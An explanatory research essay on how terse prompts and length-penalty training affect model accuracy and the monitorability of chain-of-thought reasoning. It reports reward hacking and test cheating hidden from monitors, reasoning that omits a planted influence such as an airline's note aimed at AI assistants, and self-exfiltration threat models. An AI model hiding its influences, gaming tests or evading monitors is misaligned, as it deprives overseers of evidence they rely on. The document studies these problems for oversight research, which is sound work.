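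Some tasks don't need most of the reasoning. Martin reports that on LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, a cheaper, low-effort configuration cut Opus 5.5's reasoning tokens by about 84% and changed accuracy by less than a point.

### Deleting reasoning the model had already done

Claude Code normally keeps a model's private reasoning in the conversation history so the model can read on later turns why it made an edit. To save money, Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model also lost its reasoning from the current task.

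The bug removed the results of the model's earlier reasoning, much like erasing the intermediate numbers in a long multiplication. It deleted none of the visible text, so missing caveats can't explain the complaints. The bug didn't stop the model from reasoning, and the model could sometimes have worked out the lost reasons again from the code, the tool results and its own visible messages. This might explain the repetition.

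The deletion is the clearest of the three cases for lost computation, but the evidence is user reports, with no measured drop in accuracy. Losing old reasoning is also not always a serious problem. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 and older Claude models discarded reasoning from earlier turns by default, while newer models from both companies keep it. Perhaps a model that normally keeps its old reasoning comes to depend on it and writes less of it down elsewhere.

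### Why the word limits are hard to interpret

Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added a line with word limits to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before the user's messages. Anthropic told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

The model writes its final response after it has edited the code, so shortening the response can't make the edits worse. But it can remove a caveat, such as a warning that the model never tested the program on Windows.

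Text between tool calls gives the user a progress report, but it also stays in the model's context, so it can serve as working notes for later steps. Suppose a model debugging a program writes three sentences about which functions it has ruled out, and why. If a 25-word limit removes two of those sentences, the model may lose findings it needs, or it may lose nothing because the same findings are in its private reasoning.

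Anthropic reports only the joint effect of the two limits, and it doesn't name the evaluation or explain how it was graded. If the score came from running tests on the finished code, a missing caveat could not have lowered it, and the limit on text between tool calls would be the likely cause. If a grader read the final response, the 100-word limit could also have lowered the score.

Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Opus 4.7, but not Opus 4.6, among the models whose reasoning between tool calls always goes into the private channel. If the limits did harm by removing reasoning from the visible text, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than Opus 4.7, but both lost 3%. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, since it rests on one evaluation and a rounded figure.

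Anthropic does not state a mechanism. It comes closest when it says that Opus 4.7's verbosity "makes it smarter on hard problems". This is consistent with shorter output removing computation, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether the useful text is visible or private. An instruction to write little might also lead a model to investigate less, just as the bans on commas and common words led small models to give thinner answers from the start.

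Anthropic first tested the prompt for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran. It found the drop only after users complained, when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations. Running more evaluations makes it more likely that one will dip by chance, though a dip in both models makes chance a less likely explanation. A developer who checks a length limit on a few benchmarks could easily miss a loss of this size.

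Some newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may write a progress update before a tool call. An application can show the user a summary of the update, usually a sentence or two, and send the full update back to the model for later steps. Anthropic could separate the two explanations by shortening only what the user sees and checking whether the coding score still falls.

### The caveman prompt on coding tasks

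Cavaglione (2026), in *I Tested The Viral Caveman Prompt On 100 Coding Tasks*, tried a terse style like the one CAVEWOMAN had tested on arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked in Claude Code on real software problems from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, once with the normal prompt and once with the caveman prompt added. It solved 86 of 92 problems without the caveman prompt and 83 with it.

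Haiku 4.5 can't reason privately between tool calls, so any notes it made there had to appear in its visible text. If shortening the output removes computation, this test should therefore be a good place to see the effect. On one task, the model wrote 20 passages of commentary with the normal prompt and two with the caveman prompt.

But a difference of three tasks settles little. The table shows how the 92 tasks divide.

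| | Solved with caveman prompt | Not solved with caveman prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with normal prompt | 79 | 7 |
| Not solved with normal prompt | 4 | 2 |

Only 11 tasks had different outcomes under the two prompts. If the caveman prompt made no difference, each of those tasks would be equally likely to favor either prompt, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 would occur about 55% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 4, so the test is compatible with a serious harm, no effect or a small benefit. If outcomes differed at the same rate in a larger test, that test would need more than 1,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 3 points.

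Cavaglione also ran each task only once with each prompt. A model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next with the same prompt, so the caveman style may not have caused some of the 11 differences. Running the normal prompt twice would have shown how many differences to expect without a change in style.

The prompt didn't remove much text either. Average output fell from about 15,300 tokens to 13,200, and prose fell from 13.3% of the output to 9.5%. The rest was code, file contents and tool calls. If those percentages are shares of tokens, the model wrote about 800 fewer tokens of prose and 1,300 fewer of everything else. Most of the saving therefore came from a change in what the model did, which makes this a poor test of cutting words alone.

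The caveman prompt increased the output on about a third of the tasks. In the most extreme case, the model made 69 tool calls instead of 24 and edited a second file unnecessarily. Cavaglione suggests that a model told to be terse often uses the saved tokens to explore more. This is possible, but a single pair of runs can't show it.

Martin describes a test of a newer model, Opus 5.5, on SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems. Setting effort to medium and instructing the model to keep its output to a few concise sentences cut the cost by about 24%. Martin made both changes at once, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of terse text.

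Asking for more visible reasoning doesn't necessarily help a model that already reasons privately. Martin reports a customer-support test in which an old prompt instructed Opus 5.5 to work in a scratchpad. On three tickets, the model wrote a tool call inside its reasoning and never carried it out.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders can compare scores, costs and visible text. They can also compare the number of private reasoning tokens, which Anthropic and OpenAI report even when they hide the text. These counts would improve a test of brevity. If a request for short answers lowers both the score and the number of reasoning tokens, the model has reasoned less, and the shorter visible text may not have caused the lower score. If the score falls while the count stays the same, the cause is more likely to be the missing visible text or the wording of the request.

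The counts don't show what the reasoning contains. According to Anthropic's older documentation, Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, but no setting does so for current Claude models. Developers can get either a summary written by a different model or nothing. OpenAI and Google also leave summaries off by default. Asking Claude to repeat its reasoning in the visible answer may not work either, because several of the newest models can refuse.

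Without the full text of the private reasoning, an outsider can't tell whether it still contained a note that no longer appears on screen. Lost caveats are just as hard to identify. Suppose a model replies briefly that a bug is fixed, and the fix later fails. The model may have detected the risk and left it out of the reply, or it may never have detected it. A summary of the reasoning might settle the question if it included the risk, but a summary without it would not, because the summarising model might have dropped that detail.

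Researchers can run such tests on open-weight models, whose reasoning they can read. Tinfoil, a company that hosts these models, returns the reasoning in a separate field from the answer. A researcher could impose Claude Code's word limits and check whether each note or warning missing from the answer still appears in the reasoning. The results might not apply to Claude or GPT, but Anthropic and OpenAI could run the same comparison on the private reasoning they already have.

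## What shorter reasoning means for oversight

AI companies supervise their models partly by reading what the models write. They use chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour so that the company can block a response or have someone review it. The user usually sees only the final output. Shortening a model's text can therefore take information away from the user, the monitor or both.

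### Who loses information

Suppose a user asks a model for the cheapest flight with one checked bag. The airlines list fares and bag fees separately, so the model has to add them for each flight. One airline has also put a note on its website urging AI assistants to recommend its flights. A full response might include the sums, a warning that fares change daily, and a remark that the model took the airline's note into account.

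A model that has no private reasoning and must be brief might write only "Flight B", and that is all the user and the monitor would see. The model may have picked the wrong flight if it needed to write out the sums. If its opaque serial depth was enough to do them in its layers, it may have picked the right one, but nobody can check how. Either way, both readers miss the warning and the remark about the note.

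A model that reasons privately can do the sums and mention the note before it writes "Flight B". Its choice should be as good as it would be in a long answer, but the user doesn't learn that fares change or that the note had any influence. A monitor that reads the private reasoning may learn both.

Outside monitors of commercial models often get only a summary of the model's reasoning, as happened with three Claude 4.5 models in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026). In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) recommend that developers give raw reasoning to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. Some developers have already shared it with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for one risk assessment.

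A monitor that can't read the reasoning depends on the model's actions and visible answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tests in which Astra's final answers mentioned a planted influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, which made the influence easier to detect from the answers alone. An instruction to be brief could remove these mentions, so losing caveats can harm this kind of monitoring as well as the user.

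Training a model to shorten its private reasoning may leave the visible answer unchanged. If the training removed only repeated checks of the same sum, the monitor would lose little useful evidence. But the model may also have learned to add the fees without writing them down, or to follow the note without mentioning it. The monitor would then lose evidence it needs, and the user would have no reason to notice.

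A drop in accuracy after shortening suggests that the model was using the missing text. If accuracy stays the same, the text may have been padding, or the model may now do the same computation in its layers. An accuracy score can't distinguish between these cases, but a monitor that reads the text loses far more in the second.

### Why hard tasks force reasoning into the open

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model can't keep all of its reasoning out of sight on a hard enough task. They start from the same limit on serial computation as the lost-computation explanation. Any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. They think many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's systems, would require long planning. If a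 model has to write down part of such a plan, a monitor might catch it.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud: models often write down their reasoning even when they don't need to. For instance, models that cheat on a task have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Nobody knows how much of the success of current monitors depends on this propensity alone. A length penalty directly threatens the propensity by rewarding a model for leaving out anything the answer doesn't require.

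Korbak and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the argument from necessity. The argument implies only that some reasoning appears in the text, so a model could write down harmless steps and do the incriminating ones in its layers. It doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, although models trained on human writing mostly use words in their ordinary sense. It also doesn't cover harmful actions that take little reasoning, which become more common as people give models more access and responsibility.

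The set of tasks that require written reasoning also shrinks as models improve. According to *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026), models' abilities without a chain of thought grew for years about half as fast as their abilities with one, until Astra broke the trend. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra is asked a trivia question, which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse", and told to think about anything else. Its private reasoning describes sunlight on a wooden desk, and its answer is correct. The question requires only recall, so the written reasoning didn't have to be about it.

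OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can do this when a task requires written reasoning. That supports the argument from necessity, but for fewer tasks than before. Davies and Bearman document similar concerns that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised about monitoring their newest models.

### How researchers measure monitorability

Monitorability is how well an observer reading the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it, which OpenAI also used on Astra. In these tests, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did.

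| Kind of test | What the monitor has to detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change affected the answer | A hint added to the question |
| Process | Which steps the model took | The theorem it used to solve a problem |
| Outcome property | Whether the result has a certain property | Code that cheats its tests |

The score, called g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero because it clears none of the innocent ones.

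Intervention tests must account for the chance that a model would have given the hinted answer anyway. If a model chooses option A 60% of the time with a hint and 20% without, the hint accounts for at least 40 of every 60 hinted A answers, or two-thirds. A monitor that flags two-thirds of all hinted A answers is therefore given a detection rate of 100%, and one that flags half is given 0.5 ÷ 0.67, or 75%. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that this measure excludes cases in which a hint changes the reasoning but not the answer.

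Guan and colleagues found that monitorability generally rises as models write longer chains of thought, and OpenAI found the same pattern with Astra. Monitors that could read the reasoning also did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

### Why the link with length doesn't prove cause

In the Astra tests, OpenAI varied the length of a model's reasoning by changing the reasoning effort. At higher effort a model considers more possibilities and does more checks, so the monitor has more reasoning to read as well as more words. The pattern therefore doesn't show whether a model would be harder to monitor if it did the same reasoning in fewer words.

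Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most lengths, and most of the overall gap came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, some of which were empty or nearly empty. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having less need, and less tendency, to put its reasoning into words. If that is right, the reasoning is shorter because some of the evidence was never written down, and making Astra write more wouldn't necessarily restore it.

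In two sets of tests, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol even when its chains of reasoning were just as long. One set added a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning left out that influence and gave what looked like an independent medical argument.

Training experiments are also evidence against the idea that longer reasoning is always better for oversight. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) rewarded two small models for correct answers and measured monitorability during training. Allowing longer responses could reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improved accuracy. Monitorability was also lower on harder problems, although models usually write more on them. The gains seemed to come mainly from a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, and the researchers found no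 sign that answers had come to depend more on the written reasoning.

### Training the same models to reason briefly

A better test is to train copies of one model to write less and compare them with the original. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using about 2,200 competition mathematics problems and three forms of length pressure.

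ThinkPrune cuts each training response off at 3,000 or 4,000 tokens and then checks the answer, so responses already under the limit gain nothing from being shorter. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and lowers the reward more the further a response is above or below it. The group length penalty (GLP) gives correct responses a higher reward if they are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem, so it keeps favoring shorter responses however short they get.

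The researchers first measured faithfulness, which is how accurately the chain of thought reflects what determines the model's answers. Faithfulness can't be observed directly, so they tested whether reading the reasoning helps predict the model's answer in a similar case. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has diabetes, and three other models would then predict its judgement of a patient with a higher genetic risk. For the original Olmo model, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it. The reasoning therefore raised their accuracy by 13.7 of a possible 35.8 percentage points, or about 38%.

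The table shows this percentage for all 15 combinations of model and method. The L1 columns differ only in the target length given in the prompt.

| Model | Original | ThinkPrune | GLP | L1, 512 tokens | L1, 1,000 tokens | L1, 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8 | 29.6 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 26.4 | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.7 | 29.0 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 24.3 | 26.4 |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |

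Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The results aren't all independent, because each L1 model appears three times. Six of the nine trained models had a significant drop in at least one setting.

Shorter text is a poor explanation for the drops in score. With L1, two of the three models had their lowest scores at the longest target. GLP shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its score.

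Most of the loss in faithfulness came from less consistent answers. If a model answers yes to the same question 60% of the time, no explanation can help anyone predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured consistency by asking each question ten times. Across the 15 settings, changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

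The diabetes task shows how this happens. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes for about half of the prediabetic patients and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main risk, but a reader could no longer use that to predict the model's answer. The model's faithfulness score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

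The reasoning itself also got somewhat worse. When a small change to the case changed the model's answer, the original models' reasoning already tended to mislead the predictors, and after training it misled them more in 10 of the 15 settings.

The inconsistency might be a sign of lost computation, since a model that reasons less thoroughly about a borderline case could reach a different decision each time. But the models were trained on mathematics and then tested on decisions about patients and bank customers, and the study compares them only with the original models, so the mathematics training could also have contributed. Comparing them with a copy trained on the same problems without length pressure would show how much of the inconsistency came from learning to be brief.

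### Whether shorter reasoning hides influence

Monitorability held up better. In one test, the model learned about a user's views before helping them with a decision, and the monitor had to detect whether the model had adjusted its answer to suit those views. No trained model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below its original's, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains usually began by summarising the user's profile.

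In the other test, the researchers added a sentence to medical questions saying that most colleagues or doctors favoured a certain wrong answer. Most trained models lost 0.1 or less. But with a target of 512 tokens, all three L1 models lost more than 0.2, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

These losses depended more on how far training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model's than on its absolute length, which didn't predict them. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49 compared with 0.83.

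The shortened chains hid the influence in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the added sentence. The monitor judged that the model had ignored the sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often presented the sentence as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached on medical grounds. These cases rose from 11% to 37%.

Shorter reasoning can omit a sentence such as "most doctors say D, so I'll choose D", which contains hardly any computation and which the model doesn't need to write in order to choose D. This resembles the loss of a caveat, except that the sentence is missing from the private reasoning, where the monitor would have read it.

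Some trained models also became easier to mislead, which a monitorability score doesn't show. The sentence about what most doctors diagnose raised the Olmo model's chance of giving the suggested answer by 25 percentage points before GLP training and by 39 points after it. The trained model may have done less of the medical reasoning that would have led it to reject the suggestion.

### Why other studies found more harm

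Lewis-Lim and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies of length penalties. Matt MacDermott and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalising word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although their models learned to exploit flaws in the reward while reasoning in Chinese. In 2026, Max Kaufmann and colleagues predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this in toy tasks by penalising reasoning above a fixed length.

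A fourth study found that a length penalty reduced monitorability in a much larger model. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b with the penalty, and another language model rated its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. The combined rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

These findings are compatible if the harm from shortening depends on how much text the monitor needs. A model can mention a user's political views in one sentence, so a chain can lose most of its length and still contain the evidence. Anwar and colleagues rate whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, so every skipped step can lower the rating. In the flight example, a shortened chain might still mention the airline's note but leave out the sums. It would then do well on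 an intervention test but badly on a completeness rating.

The amount of pressure matters too, as the medical questions show. The type of penalty alone probably can't explain Kaufmann and colleagues' result, because ThinkPrune also acts only above a fixed length, and it damaged faithfulness the least overall. Kaufmann and colleagues' toy tasks may have required evidence that took more text to state, or that the model didn't need for its answer.

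None of this shows what happens with agents on long tasks, where monitors matter most. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, a set of agent tasks with hidden harmful objectives, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete the tasks reliably enough for a test.

### Training reasoning to be more informative

Developers might be able to repair some of the damage with further training. Anwar and colleagues' method rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. The model writes several chains of reasoning and outputs for the same question, and the program calculates how likely each output would be after each chain. Suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own chain and 20% after each of three others. The output is more than twice as likely after its own chain as the 35% average across all four, so that chain gets a reward. If the output were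 equally likely after all four, the chain would get no reward.

The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, because the model could otherwise raise its score by giving words private meanings. It doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor.

The table shows the results after Anwar and colleagues first shortened the model's reasoning and then applied this method.

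| Test | Original rating | Rating after length penalty | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Restoring much of the lost information evidently took little text, at least on GPQA-Diamond, although the loss there was only about 0.3 points. The recovery was weakest on AIME, whose competition problems probably need the most steps. We would expect this if some of the missing text was computation, which takes more tokens to write out than an admission does.

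A chain can also earn a high reward by stating the final answer, which predicts the output very well without explaining it. Anwar and colleagues checked whether passages in the reasoning changed the probability of the final answer. The share of the shortened model's chains with at least one such passage rose from 37.4% to 41.9%. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the answers came to depend more on the reasoning.

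Another test of the method used a small model trained to cheat on programming tests without revealing it. Before the repair, the model cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, and a monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, the model cheated in 26.6% of its solutions, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating. The reasoning became more informative partly because the model behaved differently, and the monitor still missed most of the remaining cheating.

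Other training data may also help. Xiong and colleagues took models trained on mathematics, code and science and trained them further on following detailed instructions. Peak monitorability rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for a smaller DeepSeek model. But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures faithfulness and efficiency separately, found it much easier to make reasoning efficient than faithful.

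Changing the model's design is another option. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) describes a model that can stop before its last layer and is rewarded for using less computation per token, which pushes complex reasoning into the text. Researchers have tested this only as a proof of concept. This design would also tend to make the reasoning longer, so a developer would lose some of the savings from short reasoning.
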